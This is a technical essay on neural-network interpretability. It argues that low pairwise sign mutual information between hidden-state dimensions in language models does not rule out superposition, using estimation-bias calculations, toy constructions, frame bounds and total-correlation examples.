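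| Model | Mean, isolated tokens | Mean, running text | Maximum, isolated tokens | Maximum, running text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0036 | 0.0005 | 0.073 | 0.009 |

For Gaussian pairs, these averages would correspond to correlations between about 0.03 and 0.11. The 2018 experiment could not have detected dependence this weak, because its estimator returned 0.012 nats (0.017 bits) for independent samples. The largest average, 0.0036 bits between signs, converts to about 0.009 bits between full values, roughly half that amount.

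The averages don't depend on a few unusual pairs in the sample. The most dependent pair in Qwen3-32B, at 0.073 bits, contributes 0.00007 bits to that model's average of 0.0036 bits.

Nalagatla and colleagues summarize these results by saying that pairwise mutual information is below 0.006 bits. All eight averages are below that limit, but all eight maxima exceed it. The lowest maximum is 0.009 bits, and the highest is twelve times the limit.

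Average mutual information in context is about a seventh of its value for isolated tokens in Qwen3-32B and very slightly lower in Mistral, but it is slightly higher in Qwen 3.5-4B and three times as high in Gemma. They also write that mutual information is lower in context, which holds only for the first two of these models.

This comparison is less certain because estimation bias is probably larger for running text than for isolated tokens. The Qwen3-32B figure limits the bias in that model to at most 0.0005 bits, since an average estimate can't be lower than its own bias. A bias that small implies that each text was equivalent to at least seven independent observations.

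Suppose each text counted as ten independent samples. The bias would then be about 0.0004 bits, and subtracting it would leave about 0.0005 bits for both Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma in running text. The average would then fall with context in Qwen 3.5-4B but still rise in Gemma. The claim that context lowers dependence may therefore be correct for three of the four models, but the published figures establish it only for Qwen3-32B, where the fall is large even though the bias makes it look smaller.

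The results also depend on whether the researchers took signs relative to zero or to each dimension's average. Nalagatla and colleagues don't specify which they used for the pairwise measurements, and they use both elsewhere in the paper. The choice matters most for dimensions that rarely change sign. For a weakly correlated Gaussian pair whose averages both lie two standard deviations from zero, signs relative to zero share about 1/24 as much information as signs relative to the average.

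This could explain the odd result for Gemma. Nalagatla and colleagues found that the offsets of Gemma's dimensions are about four times larger for isolated tokens than for running text. If they measured signs relative to zero, the offsets would lower the average especially for isolated tokens, and Gemma's apparent rise in context might come from that choice.

### Vision and audio models

Nalagatla and colleagues also report average pairwise mutual information for three smaller transformers with 768 dimensions each. The average is 0.001 bits for both DINOv2 (an image model trained without labels) and ViT-Base (an image classifier), and 0.002 bits for AST (a sound classifier). Only 0.1% of the pairs in DINOv2 exceeded 0.01 bits. They conclude that pairwise independence occurs across all these kinds of data and doesn't depend on the training objective.

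The samples in these tests were small. The researchers used 1,000 images in their other experiments on the image models. If they used the same images here, the estimate for two independent signs would average 0.0007 bits, even though the true value is zero. The reported average of 0.001 bits is rounded, so after subtracting this bias, the true average could be anywhere from zero to about 0.0008 bits.

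Low dependence is still a reasonable description of the image models, but the data are too coarse for a precise comparison with the language models. The 0.1% of strongly dependent pairs are probably not all noise, since with 1,000 images only about 0.02% of independent pairs would exceed 0.01 bits.

### Strong pairs in a random sample

A model with 2,560 dimensions has 3,275,520 pairs, so a sample of 1,000 pairs covers about one in 3,300. That is enough to estimate an average, but not to learn much about rare, strong relationships.

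In an extreme case where every dimension has an exact duplicate elsewhere in the hidden state, the model has 1,280 duplicate pairs, and a random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 68% chance of containing none of them. If every duplicate pair shared a full bit and all other pairs were independent, the average mutual information over all pairs would be only 0.0004 bits.

Nalagatla and colleagues studied four models, which makes this case less plausible as a general pattern. If every dimension in all four had a duplicate, one sample per model would miss all the duplicates about 30% of the time, and less often if the researchers chose new pairs for running text. But the samples can't rule out weaker versions, in which only some dimensions have a close partner. When a sample of 1,000 pairs contains none above some level, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows 0.3% of all pairs to exceed it. In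 a model with 2,560 dimensions, that is about 9,800 pairs, or an average of seven or eight strong partners per dimension.

Qwen3-32B has about 13.1 million pairs of hidden-state dimensions. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, one reached 0.073 bits of mutual information on isolated tokens, which suggests that about 13,000 of all the pairs are at least as dependent. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single pair, and its 95% range is about 300 to 73,000.

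Researchers can examine every pair of dimensions instead of a sample. They can write the signs as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, and multiply the transpose of this table by the table itself. The result gives the number of tokens on which both dimensions in each pair are positive. Together with the number of tokens on which each dimension is positive, this determines all four cells of every sign table. For 25,600 tokens and 2,560 dimensions, the calculation needs about 170 billion multiplications, which would take a modern graphics processor a few seconds at most. It would show how many strong pairs there are and whether they form groups.

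### Redundant channels in image networks

Research on pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it takes less computation to run, gives some reason to expect such groups. If removing a unit does little harm to the network's performance, other units may carry the same information.

In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) studied how much information a channel in a convolutional image network carries about the classification task and, separately, whether other channels in the same layer can supply what the network loses when that channel is removed. Channels are the units of a convolutional network, and each applies one small filter at every position in the image. The researchers trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 five times each on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

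One study measured the overlap between channels by calculating the correlation between each pair in a layer, using 5,000 training images and counting every image position as a sample. It converted each correlation into mutual information with the formula for jointly Gaussian variables, then averaged each channel's values over all the other channels in the layer.

They then removed channels and tested whether peers could replace them. Overlap with peers helped to predict which channels the network could lose, beyond what the researchers could predict from a channel's relevance to the task and the amount of input variation it captured. When they pruned the networks to equal computational budgets, measures of a channel's input and overlap were more reliable guides than measures of its relevance. (In VGG-16, the size of a channel's weights remained the best single score.)

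In early layers, a channel's replacement was more often a single near-duplicate, while in deeper layers it was more often a group of channels that could jointly supply the lost information. The overlaps also formed clusters, so sampling random pairs is a poor way to find them, because most pairs fall across different clusters. In the deeper layers, even measuring every pair could miss much of the redundancy, since a channel may overlap only slightly with each member of the group that can replace it.

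These results are compatible with the low averages. In a layer of 512 channels where each channel had one near-copy, with a correlation of 0.99, and was independent of all the others, each pair of near-copies would share 2.8 bits if the values were Gaussian. But only one of the 511 other channels would be a given channel's near-copy, so the average over all pairs would be only 0.0055 bits. A network in which every unit is almost completely redundant could therefore meet the criterion of an average below 0.006 bits.

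Safaai and colleagues also found that overlap between channels differs from shared information about the task. For pairs of channels, they estimated how much information about the network's classification margin (its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other) either channel could supply alone. In ResNet-18 and VGG-16, channels that shared more of this information tended to overlap slightly less with other channels, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.18.

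Two dimensions can have low pairwise mutual information and still represent the same feature, because the task-relevant part of a dimension may account for only a small part of its variation. Suppose the same feature makes up a tenth of the variance of each dimension, and everything else in them is independent. Their correlation is 0.1. If they are Gaussian, they share only 0.007 bits, even though they are equally informative about the feature.

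The overlap measure used by Safaai and colleagues assumes Gaussian values, and their main experiments are on convolutional networks, so the amount of redundancy in a language model's residual stream could be quite different. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, though, so an average over all pairs can still be very low in a layer with a lot of redundancy.

### Dimensions with extreme values

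Language models often have a few dimensions whose values are far larger than the rest. A random sample of pairs gives almost no information about how these dimensions relate to one another. If five of 2,560 dimensions are extreme, a sample of 1,000 pairs will include about four pairs with one extreme dimension, and has about a 0.3% chance of including a pair in which both are extreme.

Signs are also badly suited to extreme dimensions. If a dimension is large and positive on every token, its sign never changes and can't be used to detect dependence on other dimensions. Subtracting the dimension's mean before taking the sign doesn't always help, because a dimension with an enormous value on a few tokens and a moderate one on the others would be below its mean on most tokens, and its sign would still rarely change.

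Less extreme differences in magnitude also matter, because large values have more influence on a model's output. Nalagatla and colleagues replaced every value in the final hidden state with its sign and tested how well the result predicted the next token. On 200 prompts, Qwen 3.5-4B's top prediction stayed the same 52% of the time. When they used only the signs of the 800 dimensions with the largest magnitudes, the figure rose to 64%, and the other three models also improved. Leaving out the dimensions with smaller magnitudes helped because using only signs makes a very small value count as much as a very large one.

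The average over random pairs has the same weakness, since it counts every dimension equally. In a model with 2,560 dimensions, only about one pair in ten lies entirely within any given set of 800. An average near 0.001 bits is therefore weak evidence about whether the dimensions that most influence the output are independent. To find out, researchers would need to measure pairs of those dimensions separately and include their magnitudes.

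## Why superposition can leave pairwise mutual information near zero

Low pairwise mutual information in language models does not rule out superposition, because superposition does not always cause dependence that researchers can easily detect. A network can represent twice as many features as it has dimensions while its dimensions remain exactly independent, which is a counterexample to step 2 of the argument from independence, that shared features make dimensions dependent. Spreading features over many dimensions usually creates some dependence, but it can be much weaker than what researchers have measured, and it can shrink as the number of features grows.

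### Two features on every axis

Take a layer with m dimensions and 2m features that are all independent of one another. Each dimension holds two features pointing in opposite directions:

h₁ = f₁ − f₂, h₂ = f₃ − f₄, and so on up to hₘ.

No feature appears in more than one dimension. Since f₁ and f₂ give no information about f₃ and f₄, h₁ gives none about the sign or magnitude of h₂, and their mutual information is exactly zero. The same holds for every other pair, and all the dimensions are jointly independent.

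The arrangement also meets Shi and colleagues' stricter definition of superposition, because each direction overlaps with another and a single decoder recovers the features with little error. As in their one-dimensional example, the readings fail only when both features on an axis are active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, both features in a given pair are active on one input in 10,000. A layer with 2,560 dimensions could hold 5,120 features this way, although at least one of its 2,560 pairs would have both features active on about 23% of inputs.

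Step 1 of the argument shows only that a dimension must hold several features. Step 2 depends on a feature appearing in several dimensions, which does not follow from step 1.

Toy networks do learn opposite pairs, as Elhage and colleagues found with four features in two dimensions. But their training objective gives the network no reason to place the pairs on the axes. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, the grid of dot products between feature directions, and a rotation leaves those unchanged. If the two pairs turn by 45 degrees, the dimensions become

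h₁ = (f₁ − f₂ − f₃ + f₄)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄)/√2.

Every active feature now changes both dimensions. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, in an amount that varies continuously. Both dimensions are then zero on about 96% of inputs and nonzero on the other 4%, so you can tell from either one whether the other is zero. Their mutual information is therefore at least 0.24 bits. The features, their overlaps and the reconstruction error are the same as before, so the increase from zero comes entirely from the choice of axes.

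This arrangement can hold at most two features per dimension, because an axis has only two ends. A network that represents more features has to use directions that span several dimensions, and the dimensions then can't be exactly independent unless the features are Gaussian.

### One rare feature in two dimensions

Suppose a feature for French text adds a fixed amount to dimension 7 and another fixed amount to dimension 12 whenever it is active, and nothing else connects the two dimensions. Let A be 1 when the feature is active, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Once we know A, dimension 7 tells us nothing more about dimension 12. The two dimensions therefore can't share more information than dimension 7 shares with A, and that can't exceed the entropy of A:

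I(h₇;h₁₂) ≤ I(h₇;A) ≤ H₂(p).

| Probability that the feature is active | Largest possible mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.081 |
| 0.0005 | 0.006 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 |

The bound applies to the full values as well as the signs, but it assumes that the feature is either on or off. If the feature's strength varies, the two dimensions can still depend on each other among the inputs where it is active. This dependence adds at most p bits for signs, because one sign carries at most 1 bit of information about another, but it can add more for full values.

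Two dimensions reach the bound only if each can be used to tell without error whether the feature is active. Normally, other features also contribute to both dimensions and hide its effect. Suppose the French feature makes both signs positive when it is active, and otherwise the other features make each sign independently positive or negative with equal probability. If the French feature is active with probability p = 0.01, the mutual information between the signs is only 0.00007 bits, less than a thousandth of the bound.

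How low the bound is in practice depends on how rare features are. When Nalagatla and colleagues searched the residual stream of Qwen 3.5-4B for concepts without using labels, the median concept covered 18 of about 248,000 isolated tokens, a rate of 0.00007, which gives a bound of 0.0011 bits. In Mistral 7B the median was 17 of about 32,000 tokens, for a bound of 0.0065 bits. These rates partly reflect the search procedure, which starts from the 60 nearest neighbours of a token and discards groups of fewer than eight. They are also a poor guide to rates in running text, where some tokens are far more common than others.

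For a sparse autoencoder, the average firing rate is the number of features active on a token divided by the total number of features. Nalagatla and colleagues compared their method with autoencoders of 16,384 and 262,144 features for Gemma 3-4B. If 100 features were active on each token in both autoencoders, the average rates would be 0.006 and 0.0004, and the corresponding upper bounds on pairwise mutual information would be 0.054 and 0.005 bits. The rate therefore depends on how finely the autoencoder divides the model's representations, and a few features can be active much of the time even when the average is low.

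The bound is useful when two dimensions share one feature, but not when they share thousands. With several shared features, the bound is the sum of their entropies. For 10,000 features that are each active on one input in 10,000, that sum is almost 15 bits, far too high to explain why the measured values are low.

### Many features in random directions

Two dimensions can share thousands of features and still depend on each other very little. Some features raise both dimensions, while others raise one and lower the other, and these effects mostly cancel.

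To see how much remains, suppose that n features are independent and have equal variance, and that their directions are random, so each entry of W is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The correlation between two dimensions then follows in three steps:

1. The covariance of dimensions i and j is proportional to the dot product of rows i and j of W. Independent features contribute no other terms.
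2. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into the cosine of the angle between the rows. That cosine is the correlation r.
3. Each row has n random entries, so it points in a random direction in an n-dimensional space. If we take one row as an axis, the squared cosine is the square of the other row's coordinate along it. The n squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each is 1/n on average.

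The mean squared correlation is therefore 1/n, however many dimensions there are.

Each feature's direction is a column of W with m entries, so the squared overlap between two features averages 1/m. With 10,000 features in 2,560 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 0.02, while two dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.01. Doubling the number of features would halve the mean squared correlation between dimensions but leave the typical overlap between features unchanged.

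The conversion to bits depends on how many features are active at once. When many are active, each dimension is a sum of many small contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian. The mutual information between the signs of two dimensions is then about 0.29r² bits, which averages 0.29/n.

When only one feature is active at a time, that feature determines the signs of both dimensions. The n features then act like n random draws from a sign table in which the true mutual information is zero. The average mutual information is 0.72/n, the same as the bias of a plug-in estimate from n samples. It falls to 0.32/n when two equally strong features are active at a time.

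| Features | Many active at once (bits) | One active at a time (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0029 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000 | 0.00029 | 0.00072 |
| 10,000 | 0.000029 | 0.000072 |

With 10,000 features, both values are below every average that Nalagatla and colleagues measured in language models (0.0003 to 0.0036 bits). Superposition of this kind would be nearly undetectable in their experiment, because even with 25,600 independent tokens, the bias would be about 0.00003 bits.

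Using only the signs of two dimensions loses much more mutual information when one feature is active at a time than when many are. With many active features, even the full values share only about 0.72/n bits. But when one feature is active at a time in a fixed amount, the exact value of dimension 7 identifies the feature, and the feature determines dimension 12. With 10,000 features, the full values of these two dimensions then share 13.3 bits, while their signs share less than 0.0001 bits.

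### Unequal and related features

The real averages are higher than the table's last row, so something in the calculation does not match real models. One likely reason is that features differ in variance. If feature k has variance vₖ, the mean squared correlation is approximately 1/n′, where

n′ = (Σ vₖ)² / Σ vₖ².

The effective number n′ equals n when all the variances are equal, but a few large variances can make it much smaller. If one feature accounts for 10% of the total variance and the rest is split equally among 10,000 others, n′ is only about 99.

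Language tends to be unequal in this way, since a few words are very common and most are rare. Suppose variance is inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth feature has a tenth of the variance of the first. For 10,000 features, n′ is about 58, and with many active at once the signs share about 0.0050 bits on average, which is more than the highest average in the four language models.

A layer without superposition could give a similar result. If it has 2,560 features whose variances fall in the same way, each feature can have its own perpendicular direction. When those directions are random relative to the axes, the average pairwise mutual information is about 0.0067 bits, which is higher than in the layer with nearly four times as many features as dimensions. We therefore can't tell from pairwise mutual information alone whether features outnumber dimensions.

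Features may also have related directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model makes concepts overlap because they are related. In its example, hand-game features interfere with one another, as do coin features, but the two sets do not interfere with each other. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models encode relations between features by aligning their directions, instead of keeping important features perpendicular. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of semantic features that had human ratings.

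Alignment between features lowers their effective number further. If 10,000 equal features form 1,000 groups of ten, and the features in each group share one direction, the dimensions are as correlated as they would be with 1,000 features.

The measurements are weak evidence that real directions are not simply random. Under the random model, the most dependent of 1,000 pairs should typically have about 12 times the average mutual information. In seven of the eight measurements by Nalagatla and colleagues, the maximum was at least 15 times the average, and in one it was 50 times. Related directions could produce these stronger pairs, but so could features that occur together in the data.

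### Comparing toy networks with language models

Nalagatla and colleagues trained five versions of the toy autoencoder and measured sign mutual information between the dimensions of its narrow middle layer. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the estimate for random directions, which ranges from 0.29/n with many active features to 0.72/n with one, where n is the number of represented features.

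| Features in the data | Dimensions | Features represented | Features per dimension | Mean absolute overlap | Mean sign mutual information (bits) | Estimate for random directions (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.333 | 0.071 | 0.018–0.045 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.333 | 0.052 | 0.018–0.045 |
| 100 | 5 | 17 | 4.1 | 0.345 | 0.043 | 0.017–0.042 |
| 100 | 20 | 41 | 2.2 | 0.052 | 0.0063 | 0.007–0.018 |
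| 200 | 20 | 46 | 2.5 | 0.068 | 0.0056 | 0.006–0.016 |

The toy models with five dimensions have at least ten times the average mutual information of most of the language-model measurements. With 20 dimensions, the features overlap much less and the mutual information falls about tenfold, to values that Nalagatla and colleagues place within the range of real transformers. They take this drop as support for their view that real transformers are not under the pressure that couples features in narrow networks, but they acknowledge that it does not refute superposition.

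The values at 20 dimensions are higher than all eight language-model averages, and superposition is still present. The networks represent 41 and 46 features and use all 20 dimensions, so Nalagatla and colleagues, using the criteria of Elhage and colleagues, count them as cases of superposition. Even in their own experiment, superposition is therefore compatible with average sign mutual information of about 0.006 bits.

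The two groups of toy models also differ in more than crowding. Between them, the number of features per dimension (the crowding) falls, but the number of dimensions also quadruples and the number of represented features rises from about 16 to more than 40. The estimates for random directions do not depend on crowding, yet they fall from 0.045 bits (16 features, one active) to 0.007 bits (41 features, many active). These estimates are rough, because the trained directions are not random and the features differ in importance, but they show that much of the fall in mutual information could have another cause.

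If crowding had stayed at 3.2 features per dimension while the network grew to 2,560 dimensions, the network would represent 8,192 features. With random directions, the pairwise mutual information between their signs would average less than 0.0001 bits. A wide transformer could therefore be as crowded as a five-dimensional toy model and still have several hundred times less pairwise dependence. To separate the effects of width and crowding, researchers would need to vary each while holding the other constant.

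The networks in the first two rows have the same reported crowding and overlap but different mutual information. Features may be active at different rates in the two datasets, or their directions may be oriented differently relative to the hidden dimensions. Both networks' overlap and crowding match those of 16 directions that point to the corners of a five-dimensional cube with an even number of negative coordinates. The averages don't prove that the networks learned this arrangement, but it is a useful test case.

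If the cube's axes line up with the hidden dimensions and one feature is active at a time, each combination of signs in any two dimensions comes from four of the 16 features. The pairwise mutual information between signs is therefore zero, even though every feature has a nonzero component in all five dimensions and the mean absolute overlap between features is 0.333. Rotating the cube would generally make the signs dependent without changing any overlap.

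The toy results also come from little data. A network with five dimensions has only ten pairs to average over, and Nalagatla and colleagues report one random seed. When no feature is active, every dimension in the toy is exactly zero, and the paper does not explain which sign a zero receives. The choice of sign could matter a great deal in networks whose features are rarely active.

The experiment better supports their claim about reading features. For each represented feature, they counted how many dimensions had the sign expected when that feature is active. This count identified 88% of the features in one five-dimensional toy network and all of them in the other four networks, the same number as projection onto each feature's own direction. The standard was lenient, since a feature counted as identified if an input containing it scored higher than an input without it more than 70% of the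 time. Still, sign counting worked in networks with known superposition, so its success in a language model does not show that superposition is absent.

Recovering the amounts was harder. When Nalagatla and colleagues replaced each value with its sign, scaled to that dimension's average magnitude, the five-dimensional toy networks kept 63–70% of the variance that the full hidden state explained. The 20-dimensional networks, whose signs were less dependent, kept only 44–56%.

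### Overlap between directions

Superposition is a claim about feature directions, so measuring the overlaps between them tests it more directly. The Welch bound, which follows from a short calculation, limits how small these overlaps can be.

Let all n directions have unit length, and add up the squares of all the dot products in WᵀW, including those of each direction with itself. This sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero and together they add up to n, so the sum of their squares is smallest when m of them equal n/m, which gives n²/m. The directions' products with themselves contribute n. The other n(n − 1) squared overlaps must therefore average at least

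(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

The square root of this minimum is the Welch bound on the largest overlap.

The same calculation explains why correlations between dimensions are a poor guide to superposition. WWᵀ, which contains the dot products between *rows*, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as WᵀW. When the average squared overlap is as small as possible, these eigenvalues are all equal and WWᵀ is zero off its diagonal. Mathematicians call such a set of feature directions a tight frame. If the features are also independent and have equal variance, the dimensions are uncorrelated. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) lists frames among the classic ideas closely connected to superposition.

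If the rows of W also have equal length, the relationship is exact. Apart from a factor close to 1 in large layers, the mean squared correlation between dimensions equals the mean squared overlap between features minus its minimum. For 10,000 random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 0.00039 and the minimum is 0.00029. Only the difference of 0.0001 appears as correlation between dimensions. The other three quarters of the overlap is unavoidable in superposition and doesn't affect the correlations.

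The pentagon is a small example. Its five feature directions form a tight frame, so its two dimensions are uncorrelated when the features are equal and independent. But neighbouring features still interfere: if two of them are both active at 1, each gives a reading of 1.31 instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps in the output matrices of real language models. An output matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final hidden state. Treating tokens as features gives more than 50,000 directions in at most a few thousand dimensions.

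Liu and colleagues studied four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they scaled the token vectors to unit length and averaged the squared overlaps over all pairs. The averages were roughly 1/m, but the data were noisy and the team did not fit a line to them. No token vector had a length near zero, so every token has a representation. Because tokens greatly outnumber dimensions, the team concludes that these models are in strong superposition.

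This is good evidence that more token directions than dimensions share the output space, but weaker evidence of how training arranged them, because random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. With 50,000 tokens and 2,560 dimensions, the theoretical minimum is only 5% lower, too small a difference to see in noisy data. Tokens are also a convenient substitute for features. There may be more or fewer properties represented in a model's middle layers than there are tokens, and their directions may be quite different.

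In toy networks, Liu and colleagues could adjust the degree of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. Under strong superposition, the mean squared overlaps among the best-represented features were close to the theoretical minimum. Features arranged this way would contribute little correlation between dimensions if they were independent and had equal variance.

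They also argue that overlap affects performance. In the toy networks, strong superposition made the error fall roughly as 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell as m to the power −0.91 (± 0.04). The agreement supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, because wider models also tend to be deeper, and they did not model the losses from processing in the intermediate layers.

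Squared overlap measures harm imperfectly because it treats positive and negative overlaps alike. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the term "harmful interference" only for positive overlaps, which are more likely to cause false readings. Two features that point in opposite directions have the largest possible squared overlap but cause errors only when both are active.

The harm also depends on how many features are active together. With random directions in 2,560 dimensions, 50 other features, each with an activation of 1, add an error of about 0.14 to the reading of any one feature. With 500 active, the error is about 0.44. *Some costs of superposition* makes the general point that a network can't store extra information just by using more directions, and that the extra directions have drawbacks. One drawback is this limit on how many features can be active at once,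 which an average over pairs of dimensions does not measure.

### Effective features per neuron

Overlaps can only be measured between directions that researchers have already identified. For the hidden layers of a real network, they first have to estimate the features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with a sparse autoencoder and then calculate how many features the layer effectively uses:

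1. For each autoencoder feature, add up its activation over many inputs.
2. Divide by the total for all features to get the feature's share, pᵢ.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares with natural logarithms, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
4. The effective number of features is F = e^H, and dividing by the number of neurons N gives ψ = F/N.

Four features with equal shares count as four effective features. If one feature has a 70% share and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, ψ is 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues interpret any value above 1 as superposition.

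For a layer with two equally used features at opposite ends of every axis, a perfect autoencoder would give ψ = 2. Rotating the pairs by 45 degrees would leave ψ at 2 but make the mutual information between dimensions nonzero. Bereska and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, saying that older disentanglement metrics measure statistical independence, whereas theirs is meant to measure compression.

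They tested the method on 100 toy networks that represent 20 features with five neurons. The values estimated with sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. The method can also detect when superposition is absent. When the researchers compressed small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, ψ did not rise above 1, and performance eventually collapsed. They attribute this to a lack of sparsity, since such tasks need most of their features on most inputs.

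Bereska and colleagues found much more crowding in an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 21,000 autoencoder features were active at some point. They put the effective number of features at 5,600 in one passage and at 10,000, or 20 per neuron, in a figure. Even the lower number would mean about 11 effective features per neuron.

These numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. When the penalty on activity was too weak, the effective number kept growing as the researchers enlarged the autoencoder, because it split single features into finer pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Bereska and colleagues recommend using ψ to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count.

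They also tried to identify features that belong together from the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix. This failed because a covariance matrix can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than the layer has neurons, so it can't reveal how many features there are when they outnumber the neurons. Pairwise correlations between dimensions have the same limitation.

Nalagatla and colleagues measured sign mutual information in four language models, but neither the overlaps in output matrices nor the effective feature counts cover any of those models. We therefore can't check whether pairwise dependence rises or falls with the amount of superposition in real models. Measuring sign mutual information in the layers of Pythia-70M would be an easy way to start, since their effective feature counts already exist.

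## Weak dependence between pairs, strong dependence among many dimensions

Sign mutual information is measured between two dimensions at a time, but the argument from independence depends on a claim about all the dimensions together, because reading them one at a time misses any information that only a group carries. Every pair of dimensions can be independent or nearly independent even if a small group of dimensions determines all the others.

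### Joint independence and total correlation

Dimensions are jointly independent if the probability of every complete hidden state is the product of the probabilities of its separate values:

p(h₁, h₂, …, hₘ) = p(h₁) p(h₂) … p(hₘ).

Total correlation measures the departure from this condition. It is the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole vector:

C = H(h₁) + H(h₂) + … + H(hₘ) − H(h₁, h₂, …, hₘ).

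For two dimensions, total correlation is their mutual information. A third dimension adds the information that the first two *together* give about it, a fourth adds what the first three give about it, and so on. The total is zero only when all the dimensions are jointly independent.

Three random signs can be pairwise independent without being jointly independent. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let s₃ be their product. Once s₁ is known, s₃ equals either s₂ or its opposite, and both are fair coin flips. So s₁ gives no information about s₃, and by the same reasoning neither does s₂. Every pair is therefore independent, but any two of the signs determine the third. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

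The construction extends to the width of a language model. Twelve independent fair signs have 4,095 different products, counting each sign alone as a product of one. If any 2,560 of these products are used as dimensions, every pair is exactly independent, yet the twelve signs determine the whole vector, and the total correlation is 2,548 bits. The largest possible value for 2,560 signs is 2,559 bits, reached when one sign determines all the rest. Real networks are unlikely to compute such products, but the example shows that pairwise independence does not imply joint independence.

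### 2,560 dimensions from 290 numbers

Linear mixing can produce nearly the same result. For example, each of 2,560 dimensions can be a weighted sum of the same 290 independent Gaussian numbers, which have equal variance. The weights are random but stay fixed, while the 290 numbers change from input to input.

The squared correlation between two dimensions averages 1/290, as it does for features in random directions, so their signs share about 0.0010 bits on average. Nalagatla and colleagues measured averages between 0.0009 and 0.0011 bits in running text for Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B.

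Any 290 of the dimensions give 290 equations for the 290 underlying numbers. Solving them gives those numbers, which determine the exact values of the other 2,270 dimensions. This dependence grows slowly with the number of dimensions used. On average, one other dimension accounts for 0.3% of a given dimension's variance, 29 account for 10%, 145 for half, and 290 for all of it.

The total correlation of the full values is infinite because some dimensions determine others exactly. For the signs, it is finite but large. Each sign depends on which side of a flat boundary the list of 290 numbers falls. The 2,560 boundaries divide the space into about 2¹²⁹⁸ regions, each with one combination of signs, so the joint entropy of the signs is at most about 1,298 bits. Their separate entropies add up to 2,560 bits, so the total correlation is at least about 1,262 bits, about half of the maximum.

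The layer in this example has far fewer independent quantities than dimensions, so it has no superposition. Pairwise mutual information can therefore be near zero when a layer has many fewer underlying quantities than dimensions, as well as when it has many more.

### The effective number of dimensions

For Gaussian dimensions, average sign mutual information mostly restates the participation ratio, a common measure of how many directions the hidden states effectively use. Scale every dimension to a variance of 1, and let the λ's be the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. The participation ratio is

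PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

This ratio has the same form as the effective number of features, with eigenvalues in place of feature variances. If the hidden states vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, it equals k.

The link to pairs takes two facts about the correlation matrix. Its eigenvalues add up to m, the number of dimensions, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries. Writing ⟨r²⟩ for the mean squared correlation over pairs, we get

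PR = m / (1 + (m − 1)⟨r²⟩).

With 2,560 dimensions built from 290 numbers, this is about 261, slightly below 290 because random weights use some directions more than others. The table applies the same conversion to the averages published by Nalagatla and colleagues, treating the dimensions as Gaussian and the signs as relative to their means.

| Model | Dimensions | Implied participation ratio, isolated tokens | Implied participation ratio, running text |
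| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 320 | 290 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 710 | 290 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 230 | 250 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 80 | 520 |

These figures are rough because estimation bias raises the measured averages, which makes the participation ratio look too small, and dimensions that rarely change sign have the opposite effect. Under the Gaussian assumption, hidden states that varied equally along only 80 to 710 directions, depending on the model and the tokens, would produce the same low averages, so these averages don't imply that thousands of dimensions vary freely.

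But the participation ratio can be far below m even when the variation isn't concentrated in so few directions, and it doesn't determine the amount of joint dependence. Suppose that one shared number contributes 5.9% of the variance of each of 2,560 Gaussian dimensions, and the rest of each dimension is independent. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.059. The average sign mutual information is 0.0010 bits and the participation ratio is about 261, the same as when 290 numbers generate all the dimensions. However, one direction now holds about 6% of the total variance, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 2,559 directions. All the other dimensions together account for only 6% of the variance of any given one, and the total correlation of the full values is about 108 bits, whereas it is infinite when 290 numbers generate all the dimensions.

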